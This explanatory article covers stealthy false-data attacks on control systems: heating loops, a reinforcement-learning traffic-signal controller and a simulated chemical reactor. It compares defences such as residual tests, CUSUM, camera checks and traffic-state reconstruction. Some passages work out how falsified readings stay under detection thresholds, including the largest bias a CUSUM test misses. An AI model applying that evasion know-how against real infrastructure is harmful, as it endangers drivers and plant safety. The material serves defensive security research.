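# False measurements within valid ranges: how they mislead learned controllers, and which defences work

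## How a valid but false reading misleads a controller

A plausible-range attack falsifies a measurement, keeping it within the range a system accepts as valid, to steer a controller that acts on it. The controller may be a thermostat, a chemical plant's control computer or a program that switches traffic lights. Many such systems discard impossible values, such as a reading of 400 °C from a room thermometer. But they accept a false reading of 19 °C from a room that is at 22 °C, and the heating comes on. The name is only descriptive. Researchers mostly write "stealthy false data injection", and some use "deception attack", "integrity attack" or "fake-report attack" for much the same thing.

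### The feedback loop and the learned controller

The true state is the actual condition of a physical system, such as how warm a room is or how many cars are waiting. A sensor measures part of that state and sends a report to the controller. The controller turns the report into an action, which changes the true state, and the sensor measures again. A large building runs many such loops at once. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, lists inputs to these loops, including the supply-air temperature of each zone, the pressure and flow of the supply air, and the temperatures of the return air, the heating and cooling water, and the outdoor air.

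Feedback helps a system correct for small disturbances. If a door opens and the room cools, the next temperature reading is lower and the heater works harder. *SoK* (2025), a survey of physical attacks on sensors, finds that feedback gives closed loops some resistance to noisy readings but also makes them vulnerable, because the loop corrects whatever error the sensor feedback implies, even one that does not exist. For example, a stabiliser with faulty motion sensors can overcompensate until it shakes the object it should steady.

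A learned controller turns measurements into actions using a rule, called a policy, that a computer fits to data or finds by trial and error. An engineer writes that rule in a conventional controller. In reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error method, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts its policy towards actions that bring more reward over time.

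Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, trained such a policy in simulation for a four-way junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds the policy receives sixteen numbers (the queue length, and the waiting time at the head of the queue, for each of eight lanes) and picks one of eight settings of the lights. Its reward is

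$$r_t = \frac{W_{t-10} - W_t}{200} + \frac{Q_{t-10} - Q_t}{40}$$

where $W$ is the total head-of-queue waiting time in seconds and $Q$ the total number of queuing vehicles. Ten seconds that cut $W$ by 100 and $Q$ by 8 earn 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The researchers computed this reward from the true traffic, never from the reports, and froze the policy after 100,000 training steps. Once frozen, it acts on the reports alone, and it learns nothing from any jam that a false report produces.

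### What the usual checks look for

Systems often screen sensor readings before using them. A range check rejects any value outside the admissible range, which runs from the lowest to the highest value the system accepts. Weather and ocean services publish their screening rules. For example, *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations* (Zahumenský, 2004), a proposal to the World Meteorological Organization, suggests a range of −80 °C to +60 °C for air temperature.

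A rate-of-change check compares each value with the one before it. Zahumenský's limits for air temperature are 2 °C between samples ten seconds apart and 3 °C between successive one-minute averages. An outlier test measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean, and a common rule flags anything beyond three. IOOS (2020), the US Integrated Ocean Observing System's manual for sea temperature and salinity data, offers a variant that limits the change between two successive readings to three standard deviations, calculated from the previous 25 hours of data.

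These checks were written to catch broken equipment. Zahumenský says the main purpose of screening raw samples is to detect malfunction, instability and interference. A snapped wire can send a value to the end of its scale, and electrical noise makes it jump. A stuck sensor's readings stop varying, so another test requires air temperature to change by at least 0.1 °C in an hour. Slow sensor drift is also an accidental fault, but IOOS acknowledges that automated real-time checks most likely cannot detect it. Operators cannot simply tighten the limits, because a rate-of-change threshold set too low produces too many false alarms.

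An attacker can imitate drift. More generally, security consultant Sarah Fluchs writes that programmers assume inputs from a physical process will stay within a natural range, and that this assumption fails when someone intends harm. Her comments appear in *The Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices Project*, an ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance article about the small industrial computers that drive valves and pumps. Fluchs recommends checks based on the physics of the process. For example, if a dam gate needs a minute to open but the signals show it opening in five seconds, something is wrong.

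Researchers who study attacks usually assume that the attacker's false values will pass the range check. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues assumed that every false value lies between the sensor's minimum and maximum, because fault-tolerant software easily catches values outside that range. They also argued that the fault diagnosis methods engineers used at the time were not enough against an intelligent attacker who knows how to evade them.

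### A room that settles at 25 °C

In a hypothetical room, the heating controller accepts readings from 10 to 35 °C and aims for 22 °C. Normal readings average 22 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If someone makes the sensor read 3 °C low, it reports 19 °C when the room is at 22 °C. That reading is well inside the accepted range and only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, above the three-standard-deviation limit of 16 °C. A sudden 3 °C drop between two samples would violate Zahumenský's 2 °C limit, but an offset that grows by 0.1 °C per minute reaches 3 °C in half an hour without violating any of these limits.

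The controller adds heat until the report is back at 22 °C. By then the room is at 25 °C.

| Moment | True temperature | Reported temperature | Temperature expected from the heat supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 22 °C | 22 °C | 22 °C |
| Offset in place, room not yet warmer | 22 °C | 19 °C | 22 °C |
| Settled | 25 °C | 22 °C | 25 °C |

The log now shows 22 °C because the controller has driven the reported temperature to that value. With an offset of $b$ degrees, the room settles at $22 + b$ while the report settles at 22. If the offset grows slowly enough for the heating to keep up, the report stays close to 22 °C throughout, so an offset that grew to 8 °C would leave the room at 30 °C with almost no change in the log. Narrowing the admissible range to 18–26 °C would not help, because the limits apply to the reported value, which the controller keeps on target. The heater's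 power limits how large the true error can get.

This assumes a controller with integral action, which adds up past errors and keeps adjusting the heating until the measured error is zero. A controller that heats only in proportion to the current error leaves some of that error in place. Suppose each degree of error adds enough heat to warm the room by four degrees. The room then settles at 24.4 °C while the logged temperature settles at 21.4 °C, which a careful operator might notice is below the setpoint.

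The record of heat supplied to the room still contains evidence of the false reading. If it is 5 °C outdoors and heat loss is proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, holding the room at 25 °C takes about 18% more heat than holding it at 22 °C (20/17 as much). A model that predicts the room temperature from the heat supplied and the outdoor temperature therefore gives 25 °C. The residual, which is the reported measurement minus the model's prediction, is 22 − 25 = −3 °C once the room has settled, and it stays there for as long as the attack lasts.

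An open window could also explain the extra heat, so one odd residual is weak evidence of an attack. Lowering the alarm threshold makes a detector more sensitive but also increases its false-alarm rate, which is how often it raises an alarm when there is no attack. Some detectors, such as the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, add up small residuals over time.

Umsonst and Sandberg (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, tested attacks of this kind on a bench-top rig with two small heaters, each with its own thermometer, which conventional controllers held near 40 °C. Their detectors monitored residuals. Integral action made the attack more damaging, as the room example suggests, but it also slowed the attacker down, and an attacker without perfect knowledge of the controller's internal state could not avoid an alarm. So although integral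 action makes the temperature log look normal, it can also make an attack harder to carry out when the residual is monitored too.

A false reading can change a controller's decisions without doing much harm. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated 20 building zones for 30 days. One controller used drifting carbon-dioxide sensor readings and another used the true levels, and both boosted ventilation at 1,000 parts per million. They disagreed on 2.59% of decisions under normal drift and 7.00% at eight times normal drift, yet air quality, energy use and comfort remained close. Saad Saoud also notes that a small error near a threshold can change an action with disproportionate consequences, though the simulation showed little sign of this. The simulated drift was a random walk, whereas an attacker would choose a direction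 and hold it, so the result is more reassuring about ageing sensors than about sabotage.

### What an attacker needs

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, describe an attacker by what they can alter, what live data they can read, and what they know beforehand about the plant, the controller and the detector. An attacker who forges readings needs write access to at least one report. They also need to know the admissible range, which is probably easy to learn because data sheets and guidelines print such figures.

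Attacks differ widely in the knowledge and access they require. A replay attack, which substitutes old recordings for live data, requires no knowledge of the system, only the ability to read and overwrite reports. A covert attack, in which the attacker cancels every visible trace, requires full knowledge of the system and access to all sensor and actuator channels. Even an attacker who knows the equations perfectly may not be able to do serious damage immediately. The attacker whom Umsonst and Sandberg modelled first had to eavesdrop to learn the controller's internal state, and then work out the detector's state. Saleh and colleagues studied an attacker who has access but little knowledge. They add that cryptographic protection does not rule out an attack, because the attacker may hold stolen credentials.

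Researchers call an attack stealthy when it triggers no alarm in a specified detector, so the term means little unless the detector is named. The 3 °C offset in the room is stealthy against a range check but may be caught by a test on residuals.

An attacker can also change what the sensor measures without altering its report. On 15 April 2026, the recorded temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose above that anywhere else in Paris, and an anonymous gambler who had bet on a daily high of 22 °C collected $21,398 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Technicians inspected the weather station, and the French weather service filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Another sensor in Paris recorded no such spike, and online observers guessed that someone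 had used a lighter or a hairdryer. The authorities were still investigating in late April (Michigan Public, 2026).

The tampering is only suspected, and the case involves a betting market rather than a controller. If the observers guessed right, the thermometer correctly reported the temperature of the air around it. A digital signature stops a forger who lacks the key, so it would not have helped, but comparing the reading with the other sensor's would at least have given reason to doubt it. Attackers can also combine the two methods. Teixeira and colleagues cite a case in which attackers drew water out of an irrigation system and corrupted the level readings to hide it.

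The falsification described so far happens while a controller is running. An attacker can also falsify the data engineers use to design or train the controller. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes a version of this attack that leaves a detector's anomaly score unchanged.

### What learning might change

Neither the room nor the bench-top rig involved any learning. A learned controller may be easier to mislead, though this is not certain, because its training can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. The Cologne policy takes sixteen inputs. If each could take just five levels, there would be about 153 billion combinations, but the policy was trained for only 100,000 steps. Most of those combinations would never arise in real traffic, but a false report can create one in which every number is individually valid. The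 policy's response to such a combination may be untested.

A learned controller can also change its action abruptly when a measurement changes only slightly. A thermostat does this too, but its engineer chose the switching point and can write it down. A neural network's switching boundaries are spread through a space of many dimensions, and near one of them an attacker may need to alter a measurement only slightly to change the action. Only experiments can show whether real attacks depend on such boundaries or succeed with cruder false readings.

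The controllers on Umsonst and Sandberg's rig contain equations that predict the next temperature, so computing a residual takes little extra work. The Cologne policy maps reports directly to light settings without predicting queue lengths, so a defender who wants residuals has to build a separate traffic model. The accuracy of that model then limits how well the defence works.

A learned controller can sometimes compensate for a false reading. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes BCOOLER, an RL controller for real cooling plant that had to deal with a miscalibrated sensor. The thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply, so a chiller set to 45 °F delivered water that the main sensor measured at 43 °F. BCOOLER could correct for this by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F at the main sensor and kept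 the plant within its limits. This correction depended on a second thermometer, and it would be unreliable if someone could alter both readings.

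## Traffic signals: false queue reports to a learned controller

BCOOLER could correct for a bad thermometer because it had a second one, but the policy at the Cologne junction has only one source of data for each lane, the radio messages that vehicles and roadside units send it. Saleh and colleagues let an attacker falsify the messages from one of the four approaches and measured how long everyone waited.

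### What the attacker can do

Each approach has two controlled lanes, so four of the policy's sixteen inputs come from the attacker's road. The attacker can read those four numbers and watch the lights, but has no information about traffic on the other three roads and no access to the neural network. They can only lengthen the reported queues on their own road, because a transmitter can add fake cars to the count but cannot remove real ones. The attack leaves the reported waiting times unchanged, which probably makes it weaker than it could be.

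The perturbation budget was 4, 10 or 20 invented vehicles per lane. The controller scales queue lengths against 40 vehicles, so adding 20 cars to a short real queue still gives an ordinary value. The attacker might compromise a roadside unit that reports totals for the whole approach, or use one transmitter to impersonate many cars at once. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one properly authenticated car can impersonate 20.

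A crude version of this trick has worked on Google Maps, which is a navigation service rather than a signal controller. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) describes how researchers slowly dragged a cart loaded with phones running Google Maps along a street. The service registered heavy congestion and routed drivers elsewhere.

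In the main version of the Cologne attack, the attacker first trains a copy of the controller to predict the next setting of the lights from the four visible numbers. This copy was right 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a copy trained on all sixteen numbers. At each decision, the attacker uses the copy to find false queue lengths that make the controller as unlikely as possible to choose the setting it would have chosen with the true ones.

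### Who waits, and why

With honest reports, the average wait across the network was 5.3 seconds. It rose to 15.4 seconds with up to 10 invented vehicles per lane and to 27.2 seconds with up to 20. These figures are averages over eight runs, measured from the true simulated traffic.

| Reports from the attacked approach | Average wait, budget of 10 per lane | Average wait, budget of 20 per lane |
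|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random inflation | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Inflation guided by a copy trained on one approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Inflation guided by a copy trained on all approaches | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always the largest queue the budget allows | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Fixed-time plan, which ignores reports | 38.9 s | 38.9 s |

At the 10-vehicle budget, the average wait on the attacked approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the average wait on the other three approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. These averages cover only vehicles on the eight controlled lanes, so they do not average to the network figure. An attacker could therefore use the same false report to get through the junction sooner or to delay drivers on the other approaches.

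The false reports led the controller to give too much green time to the attacked approach, whose share rose from 46% to 66%, and to 72% at the larger budget. Saleh and colleagues also checked whether frequent switching was wasting time on yellow, and found that the lights switched less often under attack. The controller changed setting at 82% of decisions without the attack and at 54% with it, and the share of time spent on yellow fell from 25% to 16%.

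The attack still lengthened waits when the researchers changed the amount of traffic. With 20% fewer cars, falsely reporting 10 vehicles raised the average wait from 2.9 to 10.8 seconds, and with 20% more cars, from 8.3 to 17.4 seconds. The researchers also trained five new controllers the same way. The attack raised their average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, with individual controllers ranging from 10.0 to 13.3 seconds under attack. It harmed all five less than the controller in the table, so for this kind of policy, a doubling of the wait is probably more typical than a tripling.

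These simulations included no detector, so it is still unknown which detectors the attack would get past. The attack does leave visible traces, because the overall wait nearly triples and the genuine reports from the other three approaches show cars standing at red lights.

### Knowing the controller adds almost nothing

The attacker who always reported the longest queue the budget allowed had no copy of the controller and did not watch the lights. This attacker caused average waits of 17.5 and 28.4 seconds, as much harm as the copy-guided attack. Full access to the real network did not help much. In a separate comparison over ten runs with the 10-vehicle budget, an attacker who could compute how the network's outputs respond to its inputs caused an average wait of 17.0 seconds, against 16.4 for the attacker with the copy.

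The elaborate calculation ends up at the same false value as the crude rule because the attacker can only make queues look longer. If a longer reported queue draws more green time, the best false value is the largest one available. Random inflation did less harm, which Saleh and colleagues attribute to its spreading the budget instead of concentrating it.

The copy still lets the attacker choose between saving their own time and delaying others. The attack that used it achieved its effect while altering 77% of reports instead of all of them.

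These experiments also bear on whether attacks need to exploit the sharp switching boundaries of a neural network. One method alters a report only when the copy is nearly undecided between two settings. It acted at about 4% of decisions and had no effect, leaving the average wait at 5.2 seconds, whereas cruder, persistent false reports did work at this junction. The researchers note that the method's trigger needs tuning for each junction and that they did not tune it, so it might do better if tuned.

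### The neural network or the report

Saleh and colleagues conclude that the reporting channel is the vulnerable part, and most of their evidence supports this. A controller that gives green to the road with the longest queue is working as intended. A police officer directing traffic would do the same if told over the radio that 20 cars were waiting.

Earlier work on a controller that does not learn points to the same conclusion. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) simulated attacks on I-SIG, a signal controller from a US government-backed project. I-SIG uses the position and speed that each connected car broadcasts to estimate when the car will reach the stop line, then searches for the green times that minimise total delay. The attacker did not know this procedure, but learned to predict its output from 30 hours of simulated traffic. The number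 of approaching cars and their estimated arrival times were the inputs that mattered most.

Reporting one false car per attack, with an arrival time that would keep a light green longer than necessary, raised total delay by 19%. Reporting up to ten false cars per attack raised it by 23%. The false messages carried valid digital certificates because the attacker used a genuine device in their own car and changed only what it sent.

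These increases are much smaller than those in Cologne, but the two studies used different junctions, traffic levels and measures of delay. I-SIG also limits each green to between 5 and 30 seconds, whereas the Cologne policy can pick the same setting again every ten seconds. Capping green time may be one of the easier ways to limit the harm, since it works even when nobody has noticed the attack. In both cases the likely harm is delay rather than collisions, because separate hardware in the signal cabinet prevents conflicting roads from getting a green light together. Huang and colleagues note that false messages cannot override this hardware.

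The neural network may still contribute to the delay. When Saleh and colleagues let an attacker with full access alter all sixteen inputs in either direction, the average wait reached 56.4 seconds. But such an attacker can also hide real queues on other roads, which would mislead any controller that relies on reports, so the result does not isolate a flaw in the network. The Cologne study did not run a conventional adaptive controller at the same junction under the same attack, which would be a better test.

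The closest substitute is *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared several controllers on simulated road networks with falsified inputs. On one set of Hangzhou traffic data with strong random noise, average travel time was 982 seconds under a learned controller called Advanced-CoLight, 361 seconds under a rule-based controller called Advanced-MaxPressure, and 360 seconds under a second learned controller, Advanced-MPLight. So only some learned controllers are much more fragile than a simple rule. The noise pushed inputs up and down at random, unlike the steady inflation in Cologne, so these figures are better evidence about fragility in general than about queue inflation.

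### When a fixed plan costs more than the attack

A fixed-time plan repeats the same sequence of lights whatever the traffic, so false reports cannot affect it. *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs* (Stern and Kiani, 2026) simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, with RL controllers that relied on vehicle counts. Without an attack, the RL controllers left fewer vehicles standing than a fixed-time plan did. As the researchers added more false vehicles to the counts, the RL controllers performed worse, while the fixed plan's results stayed the same. In CTS's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, a University of Minnesota article about the work, Stern calls fixed-time signals "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity". This is true of false reports but too strong in general, because an attacker with direct access to a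 signal controller could change the plan itself.

The obvious response to a suspected attack is to switch to the fixed plan. *Analyzing Robustness of the Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in Ramp Metering Applications* (2023) recommends doing this for the signals that regulate traffic joining a motorway, and then having experts inspect the detectors.

In Cologne, switching to the fixed plan would have made things worse. The average wait under that plan was 38.9 seconds, compared with 15.4 and 27.2 seconds under the copy-guided attack and 28.4 seconds under the crudest and most damaging queue-inflation attack. Only the attacker who could alter every input caused longer waits than the fixed plan. An attacker who wanted congestion would therefore have a reason to set off the alarm, since that would cause more delay than staying hidden. A plan tuned more carefully to the junction's traffic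 might narrow the gap, but it would have to cut the wait by more than a quarter to do better than the worst queue-inflation attack.

This result does not hold in every city. In the Hangzhou simulations, a fixed plan gave an average travel time of 496 seconds, roughly half that of Advanced-CoLight under noise. Before choosing a fallback, a junction's operator would need to know how badly the adaptive controller performs under a plausible attack and how badly the fixed plan performs on an ordinary day. False alarms also matter, because each one at the Cologne junction would raise the wait from 5.3 to 38.9 seconds.

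### Checking reports against the physics of traffic

Saleh and colleagues tested no defences, but they suggest some for future work, including limits on how fast a reported queue can grow, checks for consistency between approaches, and robust training of the policy.

A growth limit is easy to implement, but an attacker can evade it by adding false cars slowly, as with the slow temperature offset. As a rough example, suppose that at most one car every two seconds can join a lane, so the queue can grow by no more than five cars between the controller's ten-second decisions. An attacker who suddenly adds 20 cars to the reported queue breaks the limit, but one who adds a few at each decision can reach 20 within a minute or two. If the attacker then keeps the reported queue at the true queue plus 20, the growth limit can't detect the false cars, because the reported queue rises and falls exactly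 as the true queue does.

Oddly, the invented queue never clears. If cars leave a lane at one every two seconds, 40 seconds of green should empty a queue of 20, apart from new arrivals. A report that still shows 20 cars after several long greens is hard to explain if the junction is working. A check for this would have to track the signal history as well as the reported queues, and allow for accidents and blocked exits.

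*On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a three-level defence for I-SIG. The first level is a range check on each message. The second tests whether a car's successive messages obey basic physics, for example that its change in position matches its speed. The third compares the car's whole path with the paths of other cars. To make detection hard, the researchers had their attacker generate a false car that follows the car in front as a real driver would, then slows down or stops to mislead the controller. The first two levels could not identify such a car.

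At the third level, a neural network turns each path into a list of numbers, so that cars in similar traffic get similar lists, and a clustering method picks out paths whose lists lie far from the rest. Tests of the defence used simulated traffic and real radio equipment, and allowed one false car per signal cycle. Without the defence, average delay rose by 23.0% when every car was connected. With half the cars connected, it rose by 17.6% for a false arrival time and 8.7% for a false queue. The defence removed most of the added delay. It caught 95% to 100% of the false cars that reached it, and wrongly rejected 1.1% to 4.9% of real ones.

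When few cars are connected, a single false car can make I-SIG infer a whole queue. I-SIG estimates how many unconnected cars are waiting from the position of the last connected car that has stopped. If a false car stops far back in an empty lane, I-SIG assumes that waiting cars fill the space ahead of it. Feng and colleagues set the false queue at 15 cars because clearing 15 cars takes 30 seconds, the longest green I-SIG allows. A longer queue would have gained the attacker nothing and made detection more likely.

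The third level missed false cars that drove through at normal speed, but these did little harm. The researchers argue that an attacker can do more damage only by accepting a higher risk of detection. That seems right for attacks that depend on unusual driving, but it is less clear for an attacker who spreads a false queue over many cars that each drive normally. Their experiments did not include this kind of attack.

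#### Trust scores from roadside sensors

Another approach is to compare each message with a source the attacker does not control. Shen, Wan and colleagues use roadside cameras in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. A camera covers only about the last 100 metres before the junction, but messages arrive from 300 metres away or more, so an attacker can place a false car beyond the camera's range.

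To cover the gap, the researchers work outwards from the cars on camera with a standard model of how drivers follow one another. A car travelling at speed $v$ should be behind the car in front by a distance of

$$s = v\tau + d$$

where $\tau$ is a reaction time, typically between 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, and $d$ is the spacing between stopped cars, typically between 6.0 and 9.6 metres. For example, if a camera shows a car stopped 80 metres from the junction, and $d$ is 8 metres, the next car to stop should be at 88 metres. If the next connected car reports that it has stopped at 108 metres, its suspicion score is the difference, 20 metres.

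This may be innocent, since two unconnected cars might be standing in between. The detector therefore waits a few seconds to see which unconnected cars come into view, and works out where they must have been. It then reruns the I-SIG calculation without each of the five most suspicious cars in turn. If removing a car cuts the predicted total delay by more than a set fraction, the detector flags that car as false.

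When every car was connected, this method caught every attack with no false alarms. With fewer connected cars, the result depended heavily on how many false alarms the operator would accept:

| Share of cars connected | Attacks caught at a 7% false-alarm rate | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% | 99.1% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 78.5% |
| 25% | 95.4% | 85.6% | 69.6% |

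At a 7% false-alarm rate, an operator would get about five to ten false alarms in just over an hour without any attack, because each 4,000-second simulated run contained roughly 70 to 140 signal-planning decisions. Shen and colleagues suggest combining the results of several decisions, which should help. There is time to do so because the attacks they studied took about 18 minutes to cause serious congestion.

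An invented queue like the one in Cologne might be easier to expose than a lone car 300 metres away, because a queue starts at the stop line, where the camera has its best view. If the camera shows three cars and then empty road, a report of 23 cars is false. But vehicle messages are most useful at junctions without cameras, which cannot run this check. Stern suggests comparing vehicle counts between neighbouring junctions, which would need no camera but would need honest data from the neighbours. According to CTS, the simulation did not include this comparison.

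#### Attackers who adapt

A detector that works against a known attack may fail once the attacker learns about it. Eghtesad and colleagues address this for navigation services, where an attacker falsifies the travel times of road segments to send drivers the wrong way. They treat the problem as a game. The attacker tries to maximise total travel time, and the defender tries to minimise

$$\sum_r s_r T_r + C_f\,|F|$$

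where $s_r$ is the number of vehicles making trip $r$, $T_r$ is how long the trip takes, $|F|$ is the number of false alarms, and $C_f$ is the cost of each one. The researchers train an attacker by RL against the current detectors, train a new detector against the current attackers, add both to the pool, and work out the best mixture of strategies for each side. They repeat this until neither side gains much from a new strategy.

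Their attacker has no fixed perturbation budget, but limits its falsehoods because larger ones are easier to detect. The resulting detector beat the simpler ones they compared it with. They did not apply the method to traffic signals, but it could be used to run the test that Saleh and colleagues ask for, with an attacker who reacts to the defence.

### Rebuilding the traffic state after an alarm

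Once an operator believes a report is false, the controller still needs a replacement value. Li and colleagues' system, MDRC, estimates what the inputs would have been without false reports and passes those estimates to the unchanged controller.

It uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from data, in this case records of normal traffic from several cities. Given corrupted inputs, the model estimates the noise and removes it a little at a time, guided by the preceding traffic states and the last signal setting, until the result resembles the traffic it was trained on. If the operator knows which sensors have failed, the model keeps the good readings and fills in only the missing ones.

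MDRC cut average travel time by 6.77% under attack and by 12.75% when sensors were missing. The second figure is a comparison with RobustLight, an earlier reconstruction method, and the first appears to be as well. The gain over having no defence can be much larger. In one attack on Advanced-CoLight in Jinan, average travel time was 521 seconds with no defence, 388 with RobustLight and 286 with MDRC. The Hangzhou data show how much the benefit varies:

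| Controller | Strong noise, no defence | Strong noise, MDRC | Half the sensors lost, no defence | Half the sensors lost, MDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 496 s | not needed | 496 s | not needed |
| Advanced-MaxPressure (rule-based) | 361 s | 363 s | 1,187 s | 440 s |
| Advanced-MPLight (learned) | 360 s | 351 s | 868 s | 395 s |
| Advanced-CoLight (learned) | 982 s | 409 s | 625 s | 415 s |

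Reconstruction helps most when the controller performs badly without it. With half the sensors lost, all three adaptive controllers did worse than the fixed plan, but adding MDRC made all three do better than the plan. When a controller was already performing adequately, MDRC changed little and sometimes made it slightly worse. MDRC can also leave a badly performing controller well behind the fixed plan. On one Jinan dataset with half the sensors lost, Advanced-MaxPressure averaged 912 seconds with MDRC, against 756 with RobustLight and 369 for a fixed plan.

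The researchers also tested MDRC on an hour of readings from twelve detector channels at a working junction. They hid half of the channels, and MDRC recovered much of the missing pattern from the other half. They then connected roadside radars, a computer running the control software and a commercial signal controller at a junction for 9.16 hours. Over 32,389 one-second cycles, the system had a decision available 99.79% of the time and never recommended a setting outside the signal plan. Processing took about 38 milliseconds per cycle, an estimate that includes a separate measurement of MDRC's own running time. The trial shows that the method is fast enough for a real junction, but it involved no attack and so did not test how well MDRC would resist one.

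MDRC does not detect attacks. Li and colleagues assume that another system has already done so, and in their experiments they applied the reconstruction directly to the falsified inputs. Their results therefore correspond to a detector that never misses an attack. A real detector at a junction with few connected cars would miss some attacks, and the controller would then act on the uncorrected false data.

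The attacks in these tests added noise across the controller's inputs, whereas the Cologne attacker adds a steady, realistic queue on one road. A model trained to restore normal-looking traffic might leave that false queue in place. It would probably be safer to discard every reading from the suspect approach and reconstruct them from the other three. Li and colleagues tested a similar case by removing the data for one of the four directions. In that test, MDRC cut Advanced-MaxPressure's average travel time on the Hangzhou data from 530 to 318 seconds. To use MDRC this way, the operator needs a detector that identifies which approach has the false readings, as well as one that raises an alarm.

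Eghtesad and colleagues assume the opposite, that all false data stop as soon as the detector correctly raises an alarm. Li and colleagues list a combined detection and recovery system as future work.

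## A chemical reactor: small errors that add up

In 2011, Cárdenas and colleagues combined detection and recovery for a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor had conventional controllers and responded over hours rather than seconds. The study is still useful because its detector adds up small discrepancies, and simple algebra gives the largest false reading such a detector can miss.

### One false sensor at a time

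The threat model keeps every false value within the admissible range. During an attack on sensor $i$, the controller receives

$$\tilde{y}_i(k) = a_i(k), \qquad y_i^{\min} \le a_i(k) \le y_i^{\max}$$

where $k$ counts time steps and $a_i(k)$ is whatever the attacker chooses. At all other times it receives the true measurement $y_i(k)$. A cryptographic key protects each sensor's identity, but an attacker who has compromised the sensor itself can send any value in the range.

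The reactor is a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem in control engineering. Two gases react in a 122-cubic-metre vessel to form a liquid product. The pressure is normally about 2,700 kPa and must stay below 3,000 kPa, because higher pressure could damage the equipment or cause an explosion. Opening a purge valve lowers the pressure but wastes reactants, so the plant is cheapest to run close to the limit. Four controllers with integral action run the plant.

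The researchers let the attacker falsify one sensor at a time. When the pressure sensor reported its lowest valid value, the controller closed down the purge valve to raise the pressure. The true pressure climbed past 3,000 kPa in about 20 hours. Extreme false values on two other sensors, which measure the production rate and the share of one reactant in the purge gas, never pushed the reactor over the limit. Cutting off a sensor's data for 20 hours, which left the controller using the last value received, didn't either. An operator who can harden only one sensor should therefore choose the pressure sensor. At another plant the critical sensor might be less obvious, and finding it would take similar trials.

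### How the CUSUM test works

Cárdenas and colleagues approximated the plant with a linear model that predicts each sensor's reading from the control signals. At each step $k$, the detector compares the reported reading with the prediction, and the difference is the residual $r(k)$.

A single-step test raises an alarm when one residual is too large. The CUSUM test keeps a running total $S$, which starts at zero. At each step it takes the size of the residual, subtracts a fixed allowance $b$, and adds the result to the total. If the total would fall below zero, it goes back to zero:

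$$S(k) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(k-1) + |r(k)| - b\bigr)$$

The alarm sounds when $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With $b = 4.1$ kPa, for example, successive residuals of 3, 6 and 10 kPa bring $S$ to 0, 1.9 and 7.8 kPa.

The allowance must be slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so that the total keeps drifting back to zero. The researchers found that average by simulating 40 hours of normal operation 10,000 times, then rounded it up to set an allowance of 4.1 kPa for the pressure sensor.

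They then chose $\tau$ by counting false alarms in 20 more runs without an attack. The number of false alarms fell exponentially as the threshold rose, but the time to detect an attack grew in proportion to the threshold. At a pressure threshold of 5,000, the test took 1.8 hours to detect a report 10% too low, and 0.3 hours to detect one 50% too low. A threshold of 4,900 still gave one false alarm. The researchers settled on 10,000, accepting slower detection because the reactor took at least ten hours to become unsafe.

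### The largest bias that stays hidden

Suppose the attacker knows the model, $b$ and $\tau$, as Cárdenas and colleagues assumed, and always reports a pressure $c$ below the prediction. Each step then adds $c - b$ to the total. After $n$ steps the total is $n(c - b)$, and there is no alarm as long as this is at most $\tau$. Rearranging gives

$$c \le \frac{\tau}{n} + b$$

The published detection times imply about ten steps per hour, so an attack that stays hidden for 20 hours lasts $n \approx 200$ steps. The largest constant bias it can use is then 10,000/200 + 4.1 = 54.1 kPa.

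| How long the attacker stays hidden | Steps | Largest constant bias in the pressure report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 1,004.1 kPa |
| 10 hours | 100 | 104.1 kPa |
| 20 hours | 200 | 54.1 kPa |
| 100 hours | 1,000 | 14.1 kPa |
| Indefinitely | no limit | 4.1 kPa |

If the controller fully compensates for a bias of 54 kPa, as the heating controller did in the room example, the true pressure settles at about 2,754 kPa. That is below the maximum of 2,757 kPa in normal runs without an attack. A bias of 1,004 kPa would be dangerous if it lasted, but it sets off the alarm after an hour.

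The attacker can vary the bias over time. Over 200 steps the residuals can add up to $\tau + nb$, or 10,820 kPa. Cárdenas and colleagues tested three ways to spread this total, in attacks that each started at hour 10 and were meant to stay hidden until hour 30.

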